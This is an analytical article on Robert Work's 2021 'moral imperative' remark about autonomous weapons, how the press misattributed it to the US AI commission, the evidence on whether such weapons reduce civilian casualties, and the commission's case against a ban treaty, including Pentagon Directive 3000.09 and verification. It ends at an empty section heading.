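# Robert Work's "moral imperative" remark on autonomous weapons and the US AI commission's rejection of a ban

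## What did Robert Work say, and did the commission say it too?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. In January 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, suggested that such weapons would make fewer mistakes in battle than people do and so reduce casualties. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said. Work was vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body Congress created in 2018. The commission's draft report, which it was discussing in public that week, advised the United States not to agree to a ban on autonomous weapons. Several outlets combined Work's remark with the commission's advice and reported that the commission saw a moral duty to explore or build AI weapons.

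Most other accounts drew on *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (2021), by the Reuters journalists Jeffrey Dastin and Paresh Dave. They set the remark against a long-running dispute over banning autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had been pressing for a treaty to ban them for about eight years. The campaign holds that human control is necessary to judge whether an attack is proportionate and to assign blame for war crimes. It counted thirty countries that wanted a ban, including Brazil and Pakistan. Governments had been discussing the weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

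The dispute is about who picks the target. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, wrote in March 2021 that someone who uses an autonomous weapon does not know exactly where or when it will strike, or whom it will kill. A semi-autonomous weapon carries out the attack by itself, but only against a target or specific group of targets that a person has selected. For example, a pilot locks a "fire and forget" missile onto a target, and the missile needs no further help after launch. Work had drawn much the same line while he was still at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2017) quoted him as saying, "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit." In his example, a weapon might carry a list of five permitted targets and an order of priority, but people would have drawn up the list. He could imagine weapons that made the choice themselves, but did not want to pursue them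 "at this time". By 2021 he thought there was a duty to at least pursue the hypothesis about them.

### The commission and its vice-chair

According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members and gave them the task of recommending how the country should advance AI for its security and defence. The recommendations were not binding. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The other members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of AI at Google Cloud, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, former officials, and people from universities and research institutes, according to NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another non-governmental organisation, later complained that the tech companies on the panel all wanted a big share of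 the defence budget, according to TNW's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

Work served on active duty in the Marine Corps for 27 years and retired as a colonel in 2001, then joined a defence think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. He was under secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, ran another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and was deputy secretary of defense under three secretaries from May 2014 to July 2017. By 2021 he owned a defence consultancy. He also sat on the board of the arms manufacturer Raytheon, according to *Moralizing AI Weaponry* (Brenner, 2021), a hostile opinion piece by a professor of international affairs. The Raytheon connection is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

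The commission held its first live-streamed meeting in July 2020, after a federal court ruled that it had to open its meetings and publish its records, as Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported. Work spoke at the online meeting of 25 and 26 January 2021, which was scheduled for three hours each day. NSCAI's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021) said that the heads of the working groups would present chapters of the draft report and the commissioners would deliberate on what to put in the final one, so the text was still open when Work spoke.

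### The remark

Dastin and Dave quote Work directly on the moral claim, in a single sentence that ends with the words "this hypothesis". The hypothesis itself appears only in the Reuters reporters' paraphrase. In it, Work said that autonomous weapons "are expected to make fewer mistakes than humans do in battle", which would mean fewer casualties or skirmishes from target misidentification, that is, from attacking a person or object in the mistaken belief that it is a lawful enemy target.

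The paraphrase is vague on points that a hypothesis needs to specify. It leaves open whether the casualties are civilians, friendly troops or everyone, which human soldiers are the comparison, and whether Work meant weapons that choose their own targets or any weapon with AI in it. "Are expected to" also fits poorly with "hypothesis", because it is a forecast, while a hypothesis is a proposition that may turn out false. Work certainly used the word "hypothesis", so the more cautious reading is better supported. On that reading, he claimed a duty to find out, and "at least" marks that duty as the minimum.

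The wider context of Work's "moral imperative" remark comes from Dastin and Dave's Reuters report. The commission archived recordings of its public sessions on its website, but the press coverage mostly repeats the Reuters account. The Defense Post's *US Govt Panel* adds a second quotation, "autonomous weapons will not be indiscriminate unless we design them that way", without giving a source for it. If the quotation is accurate, Work was treating errors as a matter of design. That is consistent with his wanting the idea tested, but it doesn't show what the tests would find.

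Accounts also differ on where Work made the remark. *Autonomous Weapons Gain Support*, an item in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, has him telling Reuters that the weapons would make fewer mistakes, which suggests an interview. Dastin and Dave wrote only that he "said" so, directly after a sentence about the two days of public discussion, and The Defense Post places the remark in that discussion. "Told Reuters" looks like a habit of writers who rework Reuters stories. Gizmodo Australia also used it for Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, where Dastin and Dave had again written only "said". The commission talked to journalists after each of its public sessions, so Work could have made the remark then, but the meeting is much more likely. In either setting he was speaking for himself, because the remark was not part of the chapters and recommendations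 that the commissioners were there to deliberate on.

### The headlines

The first distortion was in the Reuters headline, which attributes the moral claim to the "U.S. commission", although the article attributes it to Work. The headline also changes pursuing a hypothesis to exploring AI weapons and omits "at least". Dastin and Dave's report was on the financial site Investing.com under that headline by the early evening of 26 January, and other outlets based their coverage on it.

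The Independent's *AI weapon development is a 'moral imperative', says US panel* went further by replacing "exploring" with "developing". The article underneath is mostly the Reuters text and quotes Work correctly, so anyone who read past the headline could have corrected the error. Computing's *US should not ban AI weapons* is worse, because it cites Reuters for something Reuters had not reported, that the commission had put the "moral imperative" in its draft report. Two paragraphs later it quotes the phrase again, this time from Work, with "at least" and "hypothesis" intact.

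Gizmodo Australia wrote that the panel had decided that "at least toying around with the idea" was a moral imperative. This is flippant and attributes Work's remark to the panel, but it is closer to his meaning than the more serious headlines are. Brenner quoted the full sentence, then mocked the commission for giving him a moral imperative to support spending tens of billions on AI weapons. He wrote that the panel wanted $20–30 billion for an autonomous weapons programme, whereas the figure in the Reuters report is $32 billion a year for AI research, listed among the recommendations that went beyond weapons. The most extreme headline was Boing Boing's joke, *US has moral imperative to develop fully autonomous terror drones, says panel*, which works only if the reader already believes the panel said most of it.

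By March, TNW was correctly attributing the phrase to Work. But it still followed the Reuters headline in describing what he wanted, writing that he had spoken of a moral imperative to explore AI weapons.

| Source | Who makes the moral claim | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Work's words in Dastin and Dave | Work | "to at least pursue this hypothesis" |
| Headline on Dastin and Dave | The commission | To explore AI weapons |
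| Computing, opening paragraphs | The commission, in its draft report | To explore autonomous weapons |
| Gizmodo Australia, text | The panel | "at least toying around with the idea" |
| The Independent, headline | The panel | To develop AI weapons |
| Brenner, text | Silicon Valley's "best & brightest" | To support spending tens of billions on AI weapons |
| Boing Boing, headline | The panel | To develop "terror drones" |
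| TNW, text | Work | To explore AI weapons |

The change of verb from "pursue" to "develop" matters because a duty to pursue a hypothesis ends if the hypothesis proves false. Work's sentence allows for that result, but The Independent's headline does not. Someone could fairly object that nobody can test a claim about weapons without building some, so a duty to pursue the hypothesis is in practice a duty to develop them. Any serious inquiry would involve prototypes, simulations and trials, but the duty would still end if the weapons failed the test.

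### The commission's written position

The phrase "moral imperative" does not appear in chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, of either the draft or the final report. But the commission did write in the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) that AI-enabled autonomous weapons "could be more precise" and so reduce inadvertent civilian casualties. It added that they raise ethical questions about human judgment and, if badly designed or used, could make escalation more likely. The final report's chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, has a similar sentence with the condition "if properly designed, tested, and used". An endnote calls more accurate targeting "perhaps the principal way" in which AI could make war more humane. Later, the commission is less guarded and says it believes that properly designed and tested systems "will bring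 substantial military and even humanitarian benefit".

Work's factual claims were close to his colleagues', though in that last passage the commission sounds surer than he did. The final chapter uses some of the same words as the Reuters paraphrase, including "target misidentification", so Work was probably restating the commission's argument when he added a moral conclusion of his own. The commission drew no such conclusion in the chapter. In a passage on weighing military advantage against harm to civilians, it leaves moral reasoning to a human commander.

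"The Commission does not support a global prohibition," the commission wrote in the final chapter of its report, partly because it would be difficult to check whether other states were complying. It submitted the report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Headlines saying that it opposed a ban were therefore fair. JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons* (2021) is accurate. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* is nearly so, but it wrongly implies that a ban already existed. The Reuters headline is half wrong because it presents the vice-chair's remark as the commission's finding, although he very probably made it at the commission's own meeting. The Independent's headline gets both the speaker and the duty wrong.

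Dastin and Dave also wrote in the Reuters report that "the panel only wants humans to make decisions on launching nuclear warheads," which Gizmodo Australia misread to mean that nuclear launch was the one thing the panel had ruled out. The commission did want only humans to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But its final report also endorsed the Defense Department's policy that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take human life, while rejecting a rule that a person approve every step of an attack. Dastin and Dave report that at the January meeting a member from Microsoft warned of pressure to build machines that react quickly and could escalate a conflict. This must have been Eric Horvitz, the only Microsoft employee among the commissioners.

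A version of the moral claim reappeared after the January news coverage. In *What's the problem with killer robots?*, a Justice Everywhere post on the final report, the political philosopher Sara Van Goozen wrote that the report argues the United States has an obligation to develop autonomous weapons because China and Russia appear to be pursuing them. This version bases the duty on keeping up with rivals rather than saving lives. It also overstates chapter 4, where the commission judged that the United States could use such weapons lawfully and should not give them up by treaty, but did not conclude that it was obliged to develop them.

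Van Goozen's reading has some basis in how the commission wrote about AI in general. In 2019 it called adopting AI for defence and security "an urgent national imperative", a phrase that Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019) put under its headline. The introduction to the commission's 2021 draft warned that defending against AI-equipped adversaries without AI "is an invitation to disaster". From these lines and the refusal of a ban, a reader could easily infer a duty to build autonomous weapons. But the imperative is strategic, and it covers everything from logistics to intelligence analysis.

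## Would autonomous weapons reduce casualties?

The idea that autonomous weapons would save lives by making fewer mistakes predates the commission, as does the phrase "moral imperative". In 2013 the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, "there may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. Arkin ran the mobile robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with some funding from the US Army. He compared this duty to one that Human Rights Watch had already asserted, to use precision-guided bombs when fighting in cities.

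### Arkin's conditional duty

Arkin pointed to the poor record of human soldiers, who still commit war crimes after 150 years of international humanitarian law. He listed revenge, bad training, unclear orders and pleasure in killing among the causes. He thought robots could do better for several reasons. Commanders can accept losing a robot, so it can hold fire when it has not clearly identified a target. It has no anger or fear. It can combine information from many sensors and other sources faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe.

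He hedged these claims. His laboratory had run its prototype only in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". He thought robots would eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and he expected this in narrow situations in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgencies of the time. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a version of the argument for general readers, that he was "not averse to a ban" but thought one premature.

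Arkin wrote about a duty to use autonomous weapons that would begin only after someone had shown that they save civilians, whereas Work's duty was to pursue the hypothesis, and it already applied. The two are compatible, since a moratorium on deployment still allows research. But someone could accept Arkin's duty and reject Work's, for example because they think the research would start an arms race.

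Arkin's point about anger is probably his weakest. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), from an organisation that supports a ban, argues that the great majority of civilian harm comes from accumulated collateral damage, not from emotional soldiers committing crimes. If so, weapons without anger would prevent only a small part of the harm. The objection doesn't defeat Arkin's other reasons, because they also apply to honest mistakes, which were Work's main concern.

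### Work's April 2021 paper

Three months after his remark, Work made a fuller case in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, the think tank he had once run. He wrote that AI would probably reduce target misidentification, "the biggest cause of unintended combat engagements". He also wrote that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, and that human operators had made most of those mistakes.

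Work's main historical example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He blamed "cognitive overload" among the commanders, who were dealing with enemy gunboats and aircraft at the same time, close to a commercial air route. Arkin had used the same case as an example of scenario fulfillment. Work thought better automation to "fuse and process data" might have prevented the shootdown. That is plausible, but the automation he describes would have helped the commanders decide without needing to choose the target for them.

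The paper has the same problem. It covers "weapon systems with autonomous functionalities", a category broad enough to include a homing torpedo from 1943 and most guided bombs. Work points out that half the bombs the United States dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. This has surely saved many civilians. But these weapons became better at hitting targets that a person had selected, which is little evidence of how weapons that select their own targets would perform.

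His evidence on weapons that select their own targets is much thinner. One example was CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for submarines where there were no civilians. Another was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the Navy never used in combat. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems can select and attack targets by themselves, but people supervise them and can intervene.

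The most relevant example is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which the military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger areas or on longer missions. A data link to a human operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

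Work reasonably presents LOCAAS as evidence that the Pentagon is careful, but it is also evidence against the casualty hypothesis, at least for the technology of the time. He writes that the risk of an unintended attack is higher with autonomous weapons than with semi-autonomous ones, whose targets a person has selected. So in his paper he makes a reasonable case that AI can make weapons more discriminating, but almost none that letting the weapon choose the target would help.

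### The source of the "half" figure

The figure comes from *Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study by the analyst Larry Lewis for the research organisation CNA under a US government contract. Lewis found that misidentification was "just as common" a cause of civilian casualties as collateral damage, in which forces hit a valid military target and also harm civilians nearby.

The study doesn't include a dataset or explain how Lewis classified the incidents. He relied on his earlier work for the military and described six cases, three involving civilians in Afghanistan and three involving friendly forces in Iraq. Work writes in an endnote, relying partly on an email from Lewis, that the figure is based on more than 1,000 incidents. That is a lot of data, but outsiders can't check it from the study. Lewis's study also refers to half of all *casualties*, whereas Work's endnote and the commission's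 refer to half of all *incidents*. The two could differ considerably, because one incident may harm a single farmer and another 23 people.

Two cases illustrate these mistakes. In Kunar province in 2011, US soldiers whose position had been attacked daily for a week saw people digging on a nearby ridge, one of them with what looked like a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The US attack that followed killed one and wounded four. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a Predator drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video reported children, but their report never reached the ground troops deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties.

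Uruzgan fits poorly with Arkin's argument about self-protection. The drone crew were in no personal danger, yet they described the convoy as more threatening than the analysts did. The case fits his argument about scenario fulfillment much better.

Lewis also described how a Patriot system in Iraq in 2003 misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the system to its operating mode without checking the track, and within seconds the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Lewis attributed the accident to both human and system errors. Still, it happened in air defence, one of the areas where Work expected AI to improve identification.

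Lewis's main point was that having a person pull the trigger does not guarantee a good decision. He concluded that people have to exercise judgment much earlier in the targeting process, not that machines should replace them. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan planned more carefully, studied what normal civilian life looked like in an area and left fewer decisions to be made under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission.

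He also reported that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their excellent cameras and precise weapons. He blamed complicated command arrangements, poor information sharing and overconfidence in the technology, and cautioned that the result was specific to that time and place. It is still important evidence for anyone predicting casualties from a weapon's technical qualities.

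Lewis suggested trying autonomous weapons first in easy environments. He recommended that states use AI to foresee harm to civilians, for example by improving estimates of collateral damage, and that they compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. If autonomous weapons proved safer, he wrote, international humanitarian law might even require their use as a "feasible precaution". This legal duty would resemble Arkin's moral one, and it too depends on autonomous weapons being safer, which is unproven.

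In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that weapons with AI target recognition "can reduce" misidentification. In the final report, it changed this to "have the potential to reduce". Both versions cite Lewis's study in an almost identical note, so the change probably reflects more careful drafting, not new evidence. The final wording is better because Lewis had counted human mistakes and had no figures on how many mistakes an AI system would make in the same situations.

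The commission was not more cautious on every point in March, though. It kept the statement that well-designed weapons "will bring" humanitarian benefit. It also removed a warning, from a passage on other countries' weapons, that AI-enabled systems might end up "disregarding threats to civilian populations".

### From fewer mistakes to fewer deaths

Even if machines identify targets better than people, they could reduce casualties by less than the "half" figure suggests, or not at all. Two examples with invented numbers show why.

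Suppose that 50 of 100 incidents of civilian harm are misidentifications, and that autonomous weapons halve those but don't affect the other 50. That leaves 75 incidents, a reduction of only a quarter.

**Illustration 2: more strikes.** Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 100 of them. Autonomous weapons cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, but they are cheap and fast, so the army now carries out 3,000 strikes. It hits the wrong target 150 times, 50% more than before.

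Nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would triple the number of strikes. In *The Future of War* (2019), Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis, who favour some autonomous weapons, accept that states could be readier to use them because they are cheap, precise and expendable. They note that American use of drones grew for similar reasons. More strikes could also be good if they replaced heavier bombing or shortened a war. A lower error rate alone therefore does not show that fewer civilians would die.

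A bigger difficulty is where the machines would work. Lewis expected autonomous weapons to do best underwater and in air defence, and against targets such as missiles, aircraft and armoured vehicles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a recent legal defence of the weapons, makes a similar case for wars between regular armies. In those wars, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones often means recognising a tank or a uniform, which machines can already do. They can also recognise raised hands and other clear signs of surrender. An anti-tank weapon might still mistake civilian construction vehicles for tanks, but on this view that risk calls for commanders to be careful about where they use it rather than for a ban.

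This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, but it gives much less support to the casualty hypothesis. Work's "half" figure comes from Afghanistan, where fighters often wore no uniform and soldiers mistook farmers and children for them. Machines are likely to be least reliable in that kind of war and most reliable where few civilians are at risk. Arkin had recognized this problem in 2013, when he set counterinsurgency aside.

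### Autonomy or advice?

Most of the advantages that Arkin and Work describe don't require an autonomous weapon. AI can combine sensor data and show the result to a person, so it could have shown the soldiers in Kunar that the object might be a sickle. A remotely operated robot can hold fire as easily as an autonomous one, since neither has anyone inside to protect. The commission's endnote on making war more humane describes AI helping to make "more accurate targeting decisions", and a person can make those decisions.

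Autonomy does help when there is no time for a person to respond, as with a supersonic missile skimming the sea towards a ship, or when an enemy has cut the communications link. Work also cites the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. Supervising every attack would take 40 operators, and he fears that requiring this would push commanders back to cruder, unguided weapons. But the Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the group of vehicles. The example is a good argument against supervising every step, but not for letting weapons find targets that nobody has selected.

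In March 2021, authors from the International Committee of the Red Cross replied directly to the "moral imperative" remark in the Just Security article *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict*. They suggested the imperative might instead be "to exclude autonomous weapons that target humans directly". The limits they proposed would still let armies use AI to support human decisions that protect civilians.

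They had two main reasons. The first is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, particularly if they learn what to target, so the people using them can't properly judge the risk to civilians. The second is that software has no moral agency and should not determine whether someone lives or dies. Testing could in principle answer the first objection, but no error rate, however low, could answer the second. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges objections like these, which rest on the fact that the weapons aren't human. Someone who agrees with Heller will care mainly about how the weapons perform, and will still need the missing data.

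Several philosophers argue for a duty to develop or deploy autonomous weapons, but they don't supply that data either. Umbrello and colleagues argue that there may be a moral imperative to develop "ethical" weapons, programmed to follow the laws of war, and that states should prohibit all others. They concede that current technology cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, but they set aside whether "ethical" weapons are feasible. They therefore assume a favourable answer to the question Work wanted to investigate.

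Erich Riesen's argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA) doesn't depend on autonomous weapons reducing casualties. Riesen starts from the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, which the philosopher Bradley Strawser had used to defend drones. He extends it to psychological harm and moral guilt. With autonomous weapons, he argues, fewer soldiers would have to make decisions about killing, and the blame for mistakes would spread to designers, companies and regulators. He concludes that a state should deploy them once they obey the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average.

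Riesen says that he is giving strong reasons, not an overall verdict, and that the technical problems may remain unsolved. His claim about blame is the most doubtful. He accepts that spreading responsibility might make drone pilots less careful, but says it can't affect how a machine behaves. However, it could easily make the engineers who test the machine and the commanders who decide where to send it less careful.

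### Minab and the missing comparison

In 2018, Lewis recommended comparing the error rates of autonomous and human-controlled weapons in similar conditions. As of December 2026, no such comparison appears to be public. The most prominent recent evidence is a single case, which concerns AI that advises people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

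Much of what is known about the causes of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, although the headline blames only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

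The causes of the Iran school strike remain in dispute. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post reported on the delay in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

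If these accounts are right, humans made the targeting decisions at Minab with help from AI, so the case doesn't test whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes. It does weaken the assumption that AI advice is safe when a human makes the decision. A person who approves a recommendation without the time or information to question it adds little protection. Lewis warned in 2018 that AI tools that help to identify targets could lead operators to trust a computer's recommendation without question. He gave Project Maven, the programme from which the system grew, as an example of such a tool.

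A fully autonomous weapon working from the same outdated data could have made the same mistake, with nobody in a position to stop it, although a better machine might have detected the school. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures. It is also using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This use of AI is meant to prevent misidentification, and people still choose the targets.

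## Why did the final report reject a ban treaty, and does its verification argument hold?

The casualty hypothesis was only part of the commission's case against a ban treaty. In chapter 4 of the final report, NSCAI gave four judgments:

1. Armed forces can use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons lawfully, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable weapons of this kind and uses them lawfully.
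3. There is little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

Together these points form the argument that the United States would use the weapons responsibly, its rivals might not, and a treaty would restrain the wrong side. That argument depends heavily on how good the Pentagon's procedures are.

### Directive 3000.09

The most important procedure is the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, which requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise this judgment before an attack, for example when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon.

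The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes the current process in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles and other objects. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the military has to test it again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

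This process looks serious on paper, and in 2021 neither Russia nor China had published anything like it, but there was little public evidence of how it worked in practice. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, and the Pentagon can waive most of that review when the military need is urgent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) shows that officials still would not say whether any weapon had been through it.

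The commission also overstated some of its evidence. It wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross had "lauded the strength and transparency" of the American system for reviewing weapons. The passage it quoted, from a 2006 guide, only lists the United States among eight countries that had such reviews and had shared the rules behind them.

Another weakness is that the directive mostly covers development. Deveraux (2026) writes in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that the directive gives commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use autonomous weapons. The commission relied on other safeguards to govern use, such as the lawyers who advise commanders in the field. These are real safeguards, but the military did not design them for weapons that choose their own targets.

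The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. According to Scharre, it kept the phrase about human judgment and tightened some of the rules. A weapon must now complete its attack within the area, not just the time, that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. A substantially modified weapon needs a new review. The new version loosened other rules. Testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Supervised defensive systems can now also protect uncrewed vehicles without a senior review.

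Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon. So the procedures that the commission praised stayed almost unchanged for five years after its report.

That changed in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the dispute "a clear sign" that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.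 That claim goes a little too far, because the Pentagon can reject a supplier's limits and still keep its own.

On 5 June, however, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The order set a 90-day deadline and requires a review of the text every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that month with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

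Congress may limit what the Pentagon can change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing reviews into law and require ways for a person to intervene. But Liang reports that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and that the administration proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office responsible for the testing.

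The commission can't be blamed for failing to foresee this, but it was judging "existing" procedures, and a president can order new ones at any time. A treaty would be harder to change, though states can also leave treaties.

### The three grounds

The commission's first objection to a treaty was that states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons after seven years of UN talks. It feared that any sufficiently clear definition would also restrict weapons the United States already had.

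This is a real difficulty, but the commission made it look bigger by writing about a ban on "AI-enabled *and* autonomous" weapons. Many AI-enabled weapons leave the choice of target to a person, and the campaign wasn't trying to ban those. The Pentagon has also had a working definition of autonomous weapons since 2012: those that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It exempts existing air defences from the senior review, and a treaty could contain similar exemptions.

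It is harder to agree on whether borderline systems count as autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the American definitions, not replacing them. CSIS wants the definition to cover both drones and the software that assigns targets to many of them at once. The Pentagon can settle doubtful cases internally, but treaty members would have to settle them with their rivals.

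The chair's draft text for the UN talks, in circulation since 2024, describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That is close to the American wording. But the draft was a basis for negotiation, and Deveraux wrote in January 2026 that states were still struggling to agree on a definition. The commission's objection therefore still applies, though less strongly than in 2021.

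The report's second objection was that nobody could verify compliance. Its third, strategic objection was that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law. It said a treaty could also divide the United States from its allies and make it harder for their forces to fight together.

The commission cited poorly performing Russian ground robots in Syria and Chinese exports of armed drones as evidence that US rivals were unlikely to follow the same standards. The manufacturer of one drone advertised it as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. In its January draft, the commission wrote that China had "developed autonomous weapon systems" and was spreading them to other countries. The final report refers more cautiously to drones "with autonomous functionalities".

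These examples are evidence of recklessness, but they don't show that either country would break a treaty it had signed. Events in Ukraine have made the commission's worry about Russia more plausible. CSIS describes Russia as having come closest to a fully autonomous drone, and as "unburdened" by Western ethical and legal limits.

The argument about allies was weaker. In an endnote, the commission wrote that as of March 2021 no ally with a US mutual defence agreement supported a treaty banning the weapons. But Brazil did, and Brazil and the United States both belong to the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which an attack on one country in the Americas counts as an attack on all of them. The commission's claim makes sense only if it meant just NATO and the allies in Asia and the Pacific.

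Even on that reading, it is out of date. In 2023 the Philippines, a US treaty ally since 1951, joined a mostly Latin American group in proposing a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, the campaign's standard for how far people must direct each use of force. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European allies had proposed a narrower arrangement that would outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and regulate the rest.

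Allies already set different standards. Britain's defence doctrine refers to "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Differences over weapons haven't stopped allies from fighting together before. Most NATO members joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which the United States refused to sign. The treaty expressly allows joint operations with countries outside it.

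The commission wrote in its draft that a ban treaty "is not in the interest of U.S. or international security", and in its final report that a treaty "is not *currently*" in that interest. Both versions left room to regulate specific types of weapon once an agreement "could be verifiable", so the new word mainly made the opening sentence consistent with the rest. It also makes clear that the commission did not oppose every possible treaty, and that verification was the condition most likely to change its mind.

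### The verification argument

The argument is that nobody could verify a ban, because whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its software, and inspectors can't tell by looking at the weapon. Foreign inspectors would need access to its code at short notice. States would refuse, because this could reveal secrets and expose the weapon to attack.

The point about software is right in most cases. Two drones may look identical even if only one needs an operator's approval to fire. If CSIS is right that the choice of target is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, inspecting the drone will reveal even less.

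The commission understated the difficulty of verifying a ban. Access to a weapon's code would be hard to get, and it wouldn't be enough. Inspectors would learn what was on the weapon that day, but the army could install different software that night.

However, the argument assumes that inspectors have to examine the weapon. They might instead examine attacks and ask for evidence that a person chose the target. The commission also treats verification as something a treaty either has or lacks, while arms control negotiators usually ask only whether they would detect a violation large enough to matter in time to respond.

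### The nuclear pledge

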